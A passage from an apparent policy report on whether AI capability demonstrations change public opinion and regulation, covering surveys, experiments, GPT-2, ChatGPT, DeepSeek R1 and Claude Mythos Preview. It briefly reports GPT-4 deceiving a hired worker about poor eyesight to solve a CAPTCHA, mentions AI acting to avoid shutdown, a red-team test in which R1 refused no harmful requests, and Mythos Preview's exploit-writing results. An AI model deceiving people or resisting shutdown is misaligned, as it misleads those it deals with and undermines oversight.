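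Matching cannot rule out every other cause. A facility might hire a better environmental manager, who both reports an old violation and prevents new accidents. The report would still be useful evidence for an inspector, but reporting alone would not make a facility safer. Facilities also report their own accidental releases, and one that has just promised to behave well may be tempted to underreport them.

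Firms can also be selective about what they report. *Big field, small potatoes* (2004) compared violations that firms reported under the Audit Policy with those the EPA found through its usual enforcement. It found that the typical self-reported violation was relatively minor, and more likely to involve paperwork than emissions. A firm may therefore be able to earn some trust by admitting small failings while staying quiet about large ones.

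### Displays of success and displays of compliance

A firm can sensibly hide its success, the subject of the accounting studies, while advertising its compliance, the subject of the pollution studies. High profits are a sign to a trade official that a firm does not need protection, or to an antitrust official that it may have too much power. An inspector has less to worry about when there is evidence that a plant checks itself for violations. In the payoff model, profit corresponds to perceived capability, and self-policing corresponds to safeguards.

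An AI demonstration can display both capability and caution, as the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview did. Neither the accounting studies nor the 33/50 programme includes a comparable case. The closest parallel is a self-reported violation, which reveals a problem at the plant but reflects well on its management. Toffel and Short's results suggest that officials may resolve such conflicting signals by looking at the firm's record. If officials treat AI developers similarly, the same disclosure could bring leniency to one company but not another, depending on their records.

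### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI capability has no agreed measure, unlike profits and emissions. To repeat Cahan's test on AI, a researcher would have to predict the score each developer should have reported, perhaps from the computing power it used, and check whether reported scores fell short when officials threatened new rules. This would not work well because capability tests change too often and there are only a handful of leading developers. A low score could also mean that a training run had gone badly.

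An ordinary firm also loses less than an AI developer by hiding success. A manager who sets aside too much for bad debts can usually count the money as profit in a later year. A developer may lose customers immediately if it understates an ability they want, but not if it hides a dangerous one they have no use for. If the political-cost hypothesis applies to AI, the evidence is therefore more likely to be missing tests of dangerous abilities than low scores on commercial ones.

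In the pollution studies, regulators showed leniency mostly through fewer routine inspections and penalties under an established law. The bodies that oversee AI are still being set up and have few routine inspections to cut. The closest equivalent is the European Commission's promise to request less information from companies that sign its voluntary code. The Commission has made this offer openly, whereas the EPA did not openly offer leniency to firms in its 33/50 programme.

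The pollution studies offer only a hint about the larger question for AI developers, which is whether good conduct makes governments less likely to write strict new rules. Innes and Sam found that firms were more likely to join the 33/50 programme if they operated in states where more people belonged to the Sierra Club, an environmental group. They take this as a sign that firms hoped to prevent tighter regulation, but it doesn't show that the firms succeeded.

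EPA inspectors could use years of violation records to decide which plants to trust, and if they trusted the wrong one, the damage was usually local. AI developers have a much shorter record under binding rules. Even a long record without serious accidents would be weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

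## What surveys and experiments find about the public and officials

Researchers cannot yet repeat the pollution studies on AI developers, but they can ask people what governments should do about AI, and the answers look contradictory. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, many more local officials in the United States wanted governments to regulate AI. In experiments, telling people about AI's growing capabilities has changed their views on regulation only a little, and in one British experiment, people who had just used ChatGPT wanted fewer limits on AI than people who had not.

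### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of elected officials of American counties, cities and townships. The survey covered 524 officials in the spring of 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out, and 504 in May and June 2023.

| Officials who want AI regulation | 2022 | 2023 |
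|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

With samples of about 500, chance would rarely move the overall figure by more than 6 points, so the rise is almost certainly real, provided that similar kinds of officials answered both times. The officials also became more pessimistic. In 2022, 37 per cent expected AI's overall effects up to 2100 to be good and 35 per cent expected them to be bad. A year later, 22 per cent expected good effects and 55 per cent expected bad ones.

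Hatz and colleagues say that they cannot rule out other influences in the same period. Between the two waves, officials could also have seen GPT-4, new image generators, chatbots from Microsoft and Google, and a surge of AI bills in Congress and the states. Almost every official must have seen some of this, so there is no unexposed group for comparison. Even if ChatGPT caused the whole rise, the survey cannot show whether officials were reacting to what the system could do or to the publicity about it.

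Support for regulation predates ChatGPT. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and found broad support for AI policy in both parties, including for some contentious kinds of regulation. But only about 2 per cent of the legislators they contacted replied, and those who did may have cared more about AI than most.

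The rise continued after 2023. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a collection of polls compiled by a group that campaigns for regulation, cites a YouGov poll from September 2024 in which 72 per cent of Americans wanted more regulation of the AI industry, up 15 points from a similar poll a year earlier. No single release in that year attracted as much attention as ChatGPT had, so part of the 18-point rise among officials may reflect a longer trend.

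The officials in the survey also had little power over companies like OpenAI. Most (57 per cent) thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52 per cent felt too poorly informed to make any. Hatz and colleagues argue that their views matter anyway because local rules can influence state law, as Seattle's AI guidelines did in Washington State.

### What information changes

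In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people want more government action when powerful AI seems closer. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to read that experts expected job-threatening AI by 2026, by 2030 or by 2060, or to read no forecast. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), forecasts with earlier dates generally did not make people more worried about job losses, and they did not increase support for limits on automation, money for retraining or a universal basic income. Taken together, the forecasts raised concern about unemployment from technology but did not change policy views.

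Only the 2060 forecast clearly raised people's worry about losing their jobs. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports the researchers' guess that this forecast seemed more credible than claims of imminent disruption. If so, many readers of the nearer-term forecasts didn't believe them, and the experiment is weak evidence of how they would react to something they did believe. A developer that demonstrates a capability is trying to supply evidence, which a forecast lacks.

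A politician's statement had a clearer effect. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, conducted in October and early November 2024. Some read a fictitious politician's statement about automation and AI, and others read nothing. The politician promised to promote the technology in the optimistic version, to protect workers from it in the pessimistic version, and to do both in the balanced version. Among people who read nothing, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The table shows the difference from this share, in percentage points, for each version.

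| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No clear change |

Political intervention can include subsidies for innovation as well as restraints on developers. People who read the optimistic or balanced statement became more favourable to tax credits for innovation. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for stronger regulation or the break-up of big technology companies. So the pessimistic statement made people want more action in general without moving them towards tougher rules in particular.

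When Battiston and colleagues followed up with 2,991 of the participants about two months later, the groups no longer differed in their policy views. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had fallen, so people had other political events to think about.

In an experiment that Battiston and colleagues mention briefly, Massimo Anelli and three co-authors showed workers videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of the workers' own occupation. This is closer to a capability demonstration than a forecast is. The videos affected support for restrictive policies such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Battiston and colleagues do not give the effect's direction or size. The results may differ from those for forecasts because these workers saw a system doing something they could judge for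 themselves.

Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered an experiment, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, in June 2026. They planned to show 1,500 people one of three videos, on how technology can replace workers, how it can make workers more productive, or an unrelated economics topic. They would then measure support for AI-specific regulation, among other things. Half of the participants would also be reminded of recent advances in AI before the questions, which would show whether the reminder alone changes what people want. The registry entry dates from before the trial's planned end and contains no results.

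### What experience changes

Reading about a powerful system and using one can have opposite effects. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports a July 2023 experiment in which 1,041 working-age British adults had to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge how persuasive two texts were and answer questions about a complex text. The researchers encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

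The researchers had predicted that using AI would make people more afraid for their jobs and more negative about the technology, but users' fears for their own jobs did not change on average. Users were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely than other participants to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to say that the government should limit some forms of it. Disappointment with the system can't explain these more positive views, since the vast majority of users rated it useful or very useful.

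The users were, however, more supportive of state-provided training and placed themselves further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people who expect to gain from AI still worry about those who will lose from it.

All the participants already had ChatGPT accounts, although 23 per cent said they never used them, so complete newcomers might react more strongly. The tasks also showed only abilities that an office worker would welcome, such as help with an email. People might feel quite differently after watching the same system write an attack on a hospital's network.

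Other experience seems to change policy views less. In February 2023 researchers invited 2,375 American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, to do paid work that was actually an experiment. They told some workers that an algorithm had chosen their task and others that a staff member had. Only some got the better-paid task they wanted. Workers with the algorithmic boss were less satisfied and put in less effort, so they had clearly noticed the algorithm's role.

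Four to seven days later, a seemingly unrelated employer asked the workers whether governments should use algorithms for decisions such as granting parole or allocating food stamps. Among the 1,502 who answered, those who had worked under the algorithm gave much the same answers as those who had worked under a person, whether or not the algorithm had given them the task they wanted.

But the work itself had an effect. Workers rated experts' comments on either AI or fashion, and those who had read mostly favourable comments about AI remained more supportive of its use in government days later. People apparently did not connect their own treatment by an algorithm with public policy until someone made the argument for them. The study is only indirect evidence about regulation, because it is about how governments use AI, not how they control its developers.

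### What gets legislators' attention

Experiments on officials are rarer. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails gave only the think tank's background, some added expert information and some told a story. Schiff and Schiff counted how many recipients clicked a link, signed up for an online seminar or attended it.

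Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent compared with the plain email, and stories raised it by 34 per cent. These are relative increases, so if 100 offices would have engaged with the plain email, 134 would have engaged with the story. The experiment detected no difference in effectiveness between expert information and stories, and it did not matter whether the email stressed technological competition or ethics.

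Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, describe emails sent to state legislators in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. One of the stories in the emails was about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. They found more engagement in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. A developer's report that its model broke into a network is partly expert information and partly a story, so legislators might well notice it even if they skip the technical details. But a legislator who clicks may want stricter rules, looser rules or just more information.

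### Trust in developers and demand for rules

Most of these studies measure how much people want governments to act, but not how much they trust the companies. The Sentience Institute's AIMS survey, which tracks American attitudes to AI, measured both in a supplement of 1,099 adults between May and July 2023. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) uses this data to estimate how trust is related to support for slowing AI down and for banning some advanced kinds. The table shows how much support differs, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread), when trust or perceived risk is one standard deviation higher and the other factors stay the same.

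| | Slowing AI | Bans | Slowing AI, allowing for perceived risk | Bans, allowing for perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | No clear link |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.20 | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Perceived risk | – | – | +0.49 | +0.59 |

People who trust AI companies are less supportive of restrictions. Among people who see the same amount of risk, the link between trust and support for slowing AI is about half as strong. Trust in a company may make its systems seem safer, but it is equally possible that people who think AI is harmless see no reason to distrust the companies that make it. Researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from a survey taken at a single time.

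The result for government is less solid. On its own, the survey's index of trust in government has almost no correlation with support for slowing or banning AI. The positive link appears only when Bullock and colleagues compare people with equal trust in companies and technology, because people who trust government, companies or technology tend to trust the other two as well.

Their measure of company trust also combines a question about care (whether developers put safety before profit) with one about competence (whether they can control their systems). If a demonstration raised people's opinion of a developer's competence and lowered their opinion of its care, the combined measure might not change.

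*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that even people with high confidence in technology companies slightly preferred government authority when choosing between ways of overseeing AI. In the survey firm Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89 per cent of 1,690 American adults wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before release. Only 9 per cent thought that rules drafted by the industry were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43 per cent thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies. Voluntary commitments may therefore do little to reduce public demand for binding rules.

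People who know more about what AI can do tend to want more control over it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) polled 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and scored them on 16 questions about current AI capabilities. Among those who knew the most, 79 per cent thought the possibility of human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of those who knew the least. High scorers preferred to leave decisions about such systems to scientific organisations, while low scorers were the group most inclined to leave them to the companies.

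This link exists partly because some of the questions were about troubling abilities, such as deceiving people or acting to avoid a shutdown, so a high score was also a sign that someone had heard about AI's dangers. High scorers were also older and more educated than average.

Among people who used AI every day, 39 per cent supported unrestricted development, about the same as among low scorers. The figure was 52 per cent among people who work in AI. This fits the British experiment, though people who already like AI are also more likely to use it daily.

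### Polls around the Mythos announcement

To find out whether Claude Mythos Preview changed public opinion, a pollster would have to ask the same question before and after April 2026. Quinnipiac University (2026) published a poll on 30 March that repeated some of its questions from April 2025. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55 per cent of Americans in the poll said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than a year earlier. Opinion was therefore turning against AI before anyone outside Anthropic's circle had heard of the model. If the trend had simply continued, that share would have risen another two or three points by mid-June, and anyone who compared polls without accounting for the trend would wrongly attribute the rise to Mythos Preview.

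Other polls from those weeks provide a baseline. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April how they felt about advances in AI. Respondents could choose several answers from a list, and 54 per cent chose "cautious" and 47 per cent "concerned". The polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority wanted stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead to China.

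On 10 and 11 June, two months after Mythos Preview, the AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely voters in a survey it designed and ran itself. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 65 per cent wanted the government to require reviews of the most capable models, while 22 per cent preferred voluntary reviews. When the choice was between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, 78 per cent chose standards and 8 per cent chose no regulation. The report gives no earlier results for these questions, so it doesn't show whether voters had changed their minds.

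Comparing this poll with an earlier one that asked different questions would be a mistake, because voters' answers changed with the alternative they were offered. When they had to choose between a ban on local data centres and data centres with no AI rules, 57 per cent chose the ban, but only 38 per cent chose the identically worded ban when the alternative was data centres with guardrails. That 19-point gap is as large as the whole rise among local officials. Hatz and colleagues avoided the problem by asking the same questions twice.

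Groups that favour regulation benefit from polls that show support for it. But the university and the commercial firms also found a wary public, so sponsorship is unlikely to explain the overall direction of the results, though it may affect the size of the reported majorities. Developers commission surveys too. Anthropic paid for one of 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 and plans to repeat it as its models improve. The survey's size and timing make it a good baseline, if Anthropic keeps the wording the same and publishes all the results, including unwelcome ones.

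### Why the results seem to conflict

The findings conflict partly because the studies used different questions. Hatz and colleagues asked whether governments should regulate AI. Menon and Zhang asked mostly about remedies for unemployment, and someone who wants strict testing of dangerous models may have no interest in a basic income. Battiston and colleagues' experiment, which had the broadest question, moved demand for intervention by up to 6.7 points, an effect well short of 18 but not zero.

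The people in the later experiments had also already lived through ChatGPT's release. If hearing that AI had become powerful had already led some of them to want regulation, hearing it again in an experiment would not change their minds. An experiment can therefore find no effect in 2024 even if the same message had a large effect in 2022.

A survey message also gives people less exposure than a real release does. Participants read the message once, and its effect can vanish within two months, whereas officials had months of new products, headlines and questions from constituents. A real release also changes what people hear from party leaders, journalists and neighbours, which a survey message does not.

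The British result is harder to reconcile because it goes the other way. Suppose that half of the local officials had tried ChatGPT by the middle of 2023 and that this lowered their support for regulation by 8 points, as it might have in the experiment. Overall support would have fallen by 4 points, so everything else that happened that year must have raised it by 22 to produce a rise of 18. If officials react at all like the British participants, their support for regulation probably grew because of publicity and worry about what others would do with AI, not because of their own use of it. This suggests that developers could have opposite effects on how strictly officials want to control a product by letting them try its helpful features and by telling them about its dangerous abilities.

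None of these studies shows whether a demonstration makes people both trust the developer more and want stricter rules. Bullock and colleagues measured these two attitudes separately but did not vary what people knew. Haslberger and colleagues varied people's experience but asked about the technology rather than OpenAI. Battiston and colleagues asked about trust in "tech tycoons", but their main results concern policies and petitions.

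Such an experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers could tell half of the participants that a company's new model can break into well-defended networks and the other half that it cannot, then tell a random half of each group that the company has withheld the model from release. They could then ask participants how capable and how careful the company seems, and how much freedom the government should give it.

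## Responses to AI demonstrations from GPT-2 to DeepSeek, 2019 to 2025

Governments have reacted to real AI demonstrations since at least 2019, though these were not randomly assigned, as they would be in an experiment. Three drew particular attention before 2026: OpenAI's language model GPT-2 in February 2019, its ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. The same questions apply to each: what the developer showed and to whom, how dangerous it said the system was, what governments did within a year, and what else could explain their actions.

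### GPT-2: a loud warning and a quiet response

GPT-2 could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It published samples, a technical paper and a much smaller version, but held back the full model. Selected news outlets got a limited demo, according to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). OpenAI also reported that the model produced a reasonable sample only about half the time, even on familiar topics, and that it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

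OpenAI then released larger versions in stages so that it could look for misuse between releases. MIT Technology Review reported that the February version was 8 per cent of the full model's size and the May version about a quarter. A version about half the full model's size came out in August, and the full model in November.

No government appears to have restricted GPT-2 in that time. The closest thing to an official response was a House Intelligence Committee hearing in June 2019, at which Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, was the first witness. The transcript, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019), records that the chairman, Adam Schiff, opened by playing clips of a cloned voice and swapped faces and discussing a doctored video of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. He mentioned text generators once, as a tool for troll farms.

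Clark (2019) described GPT-2 and its staged release in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*. He told the committee that OpenAI did not know how to produce systematic evidence of the threat. He suspected that large-scale regulation would be worth considering as the technology evolved, but for the moment he asked for measurement, research funding and better information for the public.

In December 2019, Congress passed the first federal legislation on deepfakes, according to WilmerHale's *First Federal Legislation on Deepfakes Signed Into Law* (2019). The U.S. Code's *Report on deepfake technology, foreign weaponization of deepfakes, and related notifications* directs the intelligence agencies to assess how foreign governments could use manipulated media and "machine-generated text", and to notify Congress of foreign attempts to use them in American elections. It places no duty on developers and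 does not mention GPT-2.

GPT-2 may have influenced the words "machine-generated text", but Congress had other reasons to act. Schiff traced his worry to Russia's interference in the 2016 election. California, Texas and Virginia passed deepfake laws at around the same time (Defense One, *Deepfake Threats Would Get Annual DHS Look Under Proposed Law*, 2020), mostly in response to fake images and video.

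Researchers reacted more strongly than legislators to the restricted release. CSET recalled that many machine-learning researchers accused OpenAI of creating hype and damaging academic openness, while people in AI policy largely welcomed the attempt to start a discussion about publishing risky work.

Hugh Zhang said in The Gradient's *OpenAI* that the company should have published the full GPT-2 model precisely because it could deceive people. Restricting access may be the only defence against destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons, he argued, but deceptive ones such as photo editing lose most of their power once people know how easily anyone can make a fake. The digital-rights group EFF objected to OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure". In computer security, the phrase means warning a software maker about a flaw and publishing it later, but with GPT-2 there was no software maker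 to warn and OpenAI had set no date for a full release. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the model, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce.

Withholding GPT-2 may also have encouraged others to copy it. Several researchers reproduced OpenAI's work in whole or in part during 2019. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, suspected that fewer would have bothered if OpenAI had published the model, because some wanted to prove the company wrong. That is speculation, but his cost figures are firmer evidence that withholding the model could only delay others from reproducing it. GPT-2 cost roughly $50,000 to train in 2019 and would have cost about $250 five years later.

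Clark also concluded that the misuses OpenAI had listed did happen, though mostly with much better systems released far later. In 2025 OpenAI itself said that its caution over GPT-2 had been disproportionate to the model's power. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disagreed, writing on X that the gradual release had been sensible at the time. He feared that the company was now setting a burden of proof that only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger could meet. Regardless of who is right, officials who remember GPT-2 as a false alarm have a reason to discount the next warning.

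### ChatGPT and GPT-4: capability, mass use and privacy

OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free public preview on 30 November 2022. The company warned that its answers could be wrong or biased, a much milder warning than it had given for GPT-2. By January 2023 the service had over 100 million monthly users, according to Tech Monitor. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, reporting high scores on professional exams and publishing a long report on the dangers that testers had found. In one test, the model got a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA by falsely claiming to have poor eyesight.

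ChatGPT was a smaller advance in capability than it seemed. OpenAI had been selling programmers access to closely related models since early 2022, and governments had taken little notice. ChatGPT's release that November let anyone use such a model through a web page. It also showed many officials what these models could do. Representative Don Beyer, who had gone back to university to study machine learning, told Semafor in early 2023 that "we've all been stunned by ChatGPT". Because use and perceived capability rose together, the timing of government responses can't separate the effects of the two. The content of each response is a better guide to which one prompted it.

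Italy responded most strictly, on privacy grounds. Its data protection authority opened an urgent investigation after months of media coverage and a leak of users' data (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*). It found that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training on it, gave out inaccurate information about individuals and did not check users' ages. On 30 March 2023 it ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there.

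Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) set out the Italian authority's conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to publish a clear privacy notice, let people correct or delete false information about themselves, introduce age checks and run a public information campaign. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. Stringency in Italy was effectively 1 for those four weeks, but this had little to do with how powerful the model was, since a much less capable chatbot that collected the same data would have broken the same rules.

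The authority later fined OpenAI 15 million euros, but a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). PPC Land (2026) reported that the court based its ruling almost entirely on a procedural point.

American legislators mostly turned to particular uses of AI. Hatz and colleagues, whose survey found local officials' support for regulation up by 18 points, also give counts of bills:

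| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI bills in Congress | 88 | 181 |
| AI bills in state legislatures | about 35 | 191 |

The state figure for 2022 is calculated from the reported rise of 440 per cent. Only 14 of the 191 state bills became law in 2023. States passed laws on police use of AI, automated profiling and deepfakes in political advertising. People had worried about all three before ChatGPT, so its launch probably gave legislators an occasion to act on those concerns. The bill counts are also a poor measure of strictness, because a bill to set up a study group counts as much as one that would require licences.

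Other responses did target capability. At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the government consider licensing and testing models above a threshold of capabilities. IBM's Christina Montgomery wanted rules for specific uses instead, according to the law firm Akin Gump (2023). Congress did not pass a licensing law. Altman's proposal is equally consistent with sincere worry and with Denicolò's account of a firm that invites stricter rules.

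In July seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test models before release, share information about risks and protect their models from theft. Most of the promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. The document named GPT-4 as one of the existing models that a new model would have to surpass, so these promises did not cover GPT-4 itself.

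President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers training a model above a set computing threshold to tell the government about the training, their security measures and the results of safety tests. The threshold was about five times the computing power that outside researchers think GPT-4 required, so it was aimed at future models. The order did not let officials block a release. It also covered jobs, civil rights, fraud and the government's own use of AI, so it was probably not a response to a single product alone.

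Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog and had heard cloned voices. Reed said Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain, which gave him more to worry about. So even at the top of government, fiction and fakes made by other people influenced views of AI alongside developers' demonstrations.

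The British government put more emphasis on the risks of powerful AI models during 2023, but it did not pass a law on them. In March a government white paper left AI to existing regulators. In November the government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The government also set up the testing institute that later examined Claude Mythos Preview.

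The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated AI mainly by its use, for instance in hiring, so it had no obvious place for a model with many uses. On 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch, the EU's member states agreed on a text that covered general-purpose systems. They had been working on it for months, so ChatGPT can't have prompted the idea of covering them.

ChatGPT probably affected how far the EU's AI Act went in regulating the models behind such products. In June 2023 the European Parliament added detailed duties for these models. In November, even after a year of impressive demonstrations, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on them, partly out of concern for European developers such as France's Mistral. The deal reached in December put the heaviest duties on the most powerful models.

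### DeepSeek R1: a demonstration from a foreign rival

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The model works through a problem step by step before answering, and it matched o1, OpenAI's leading model of that kind, on many tests of mathematics and coding. Anyone could download R1 or use it in a free app. The company had estimated that the final training run for R1's underlying model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. On 27 January the American chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

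DeepSeek said very little about danger, but researchers at the technology company Cisco tested its R1 model with 50 harmful requests and reported that it refused none of them.

Most of the quick responses, however, concerned data and the developer's nationality. Texas banned DeepSeek's app from state government devices on 31 January, and Australia banned it from federal government devices on 4 February. Taiwan, South Korea and several other American states also banned or limited official use, and members of Congress proposed banning it from federal devices. Officials feared that users' data would end up in China, where the state could demand it.

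Two details suggest that R1's capability was not the main reason for the device bans. The Texas order also covered Chinese-owned social media and share-trading apps, which lacked R1's abilities. Microsoft, an American company, was offering R1 to customers on its own servers within days of the stock market panic, and Washington did not ban it. DeepSeek's sudden popularity still mattered, because governments rarely ban apps that hardly anyone uses.

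R1's capability played a larger part in the debate over chip export controls. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and DeepSeek had trained R1's underlying model on chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the first version of those rules. Some people concluded that the controls had failed, or had even pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that R1 made the controls more important, because a rival that could do so much with limited chips would do still more with better ones. DeepSeek's founder had complained in 2024 that the company's problem was chip restrictions, not money.

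The United States tightened and then loosened its controls on chip sales to China over the following year. In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. In July it agreed to allow sales again, and in December it said that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200. R1 may have contributed to the tightening, but trade negotiations and lobbying by Nvidia were also under way. Officials who believed that China was close behind could have favoured tighter controls to deny Chinese developers chips, or looser ones to keep them dependent on American chips.

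R1 also strengthened the case against regulating American developers. President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI cited DeepSeek as evidence that America's lead was narrowing and asked for relief from state AI laws, less than two years after its chief executive had suggested licensing. The appeal to a shrinking lead fits Emery-Xu and colleagues' model of technology races.

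But the most visible act of deregulation was planned before R1's release. The Republican platform had promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's 2023 order, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and the day DeepSeek released R1. On 23 January, before R1 had unsettled the markets, Trump signed a second order directing agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. R1 gave the administration a better argument for the direction it had already chosen. It used that argument until the security scare of 2026 led it to seek early access to new models.

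Lawmakers did not always accept this argument. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In September California required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Trump responded in December by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

### What can be compared

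| | GPT-2 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could use it at first | Partners and some reporters; a small version for everyone | The general public | The general public, including by download |
| Danger its developer described | Fake news, spam, impersonation | Errors and bias, then a wide range of misuse with GPT-4 | Very little |
| Strictest limit on the product | None | Four weeks off the market in Italy | A block in Italy and bans on government devices |
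| Response aimed at capability | Intelligence reports on fake media | Voluntary tests, US reporting duties, EU rules | Chip controls, first tighter and then looser |

Even a few cases can disprove the general rule that restrictions depend on a developer's public warning. OpenAI's public warning about GPT-2 did not lead to restrictions, but R1 was restricted even though DeepSeek gave hardly any warning. R1 also led to tighter control of a foreign developer while helping domestic developers argue for less control.

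These three cases were chosen because they are famous, so they can't show how often demonstrations lead to stricter rules. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was a large advance over GPT-2 but drew little response from governments. Leaving out such cases makes demonstrations look more consequential than they are. The three cases also differ in almost everything else that might matter, including the number of users, the developer's nationality and the party in power in Washington, so there is no way to tell how much of the difference in response was due to capability.

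The most closely matched cases are from Italy, where the same authority applied the same privacy law to two popular chatbots. OpenAI offered to cooperate and restored its service within a month. DeepSeek told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and on 30 January 2025 the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The companies' responses to the regulator seem a more likely reason for the different outcomes than their models' capabilities, although their home countries also differed.

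## Claude Mythos Preview and the US order on early access, April to June 2026

The American response to Claude Mythos Preview is easier to trace than the responses to GPT-2, ChatGPT and R1. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, President Trump signed an executive order eight weeks later, on 2 June, and a leaked draft shows what officials had planned in between. The administration had spent its first year removing AI rules, so it had little interest in adding one.

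### What the model could do

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A flaw is a mistake in a program that might let an attacker in, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. A large improvement in writing exploits is more alarming than one in finding flaws, because attackers need exploits and defenders can repair flaws without them.

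*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's exploits with those of Anthropic's next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The best outside figures on flaws come from *The zero-days are numbered* by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws (Anthropic) | 2 | 181 |
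| Open-source targets it took full control of (Anthropic) | 0 | 10 |
| Flaws fixed in one Firefox release (Mozilla) | 22 | 271 |

In the first test, Opus 4.6 made several hundred attempts to turn flaws it had found in Firefox into exploits. Anthropic then repeated the same experiment with Mythos Preview, so better tools are unlikely to explain the 90-fold difference in results. The exploits worked in a JavaScript shell, a bare program that runs web-page code without the browser's other defences, so they would not by themselves have given an attacker control of someone's computer. In a separate case, however, Mythos Preview combined four flaws in a browser and got past those defences.

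The second test used about 7,000 starting points in open-source software. Anthropic used a five-step scale to grade the worst crash each model could cause, and Opus 4.6 got no further than the third step.

Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an attack and had a complete one the next morning. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. If these reports are right, the model reduced the skill and money needed for an attack.

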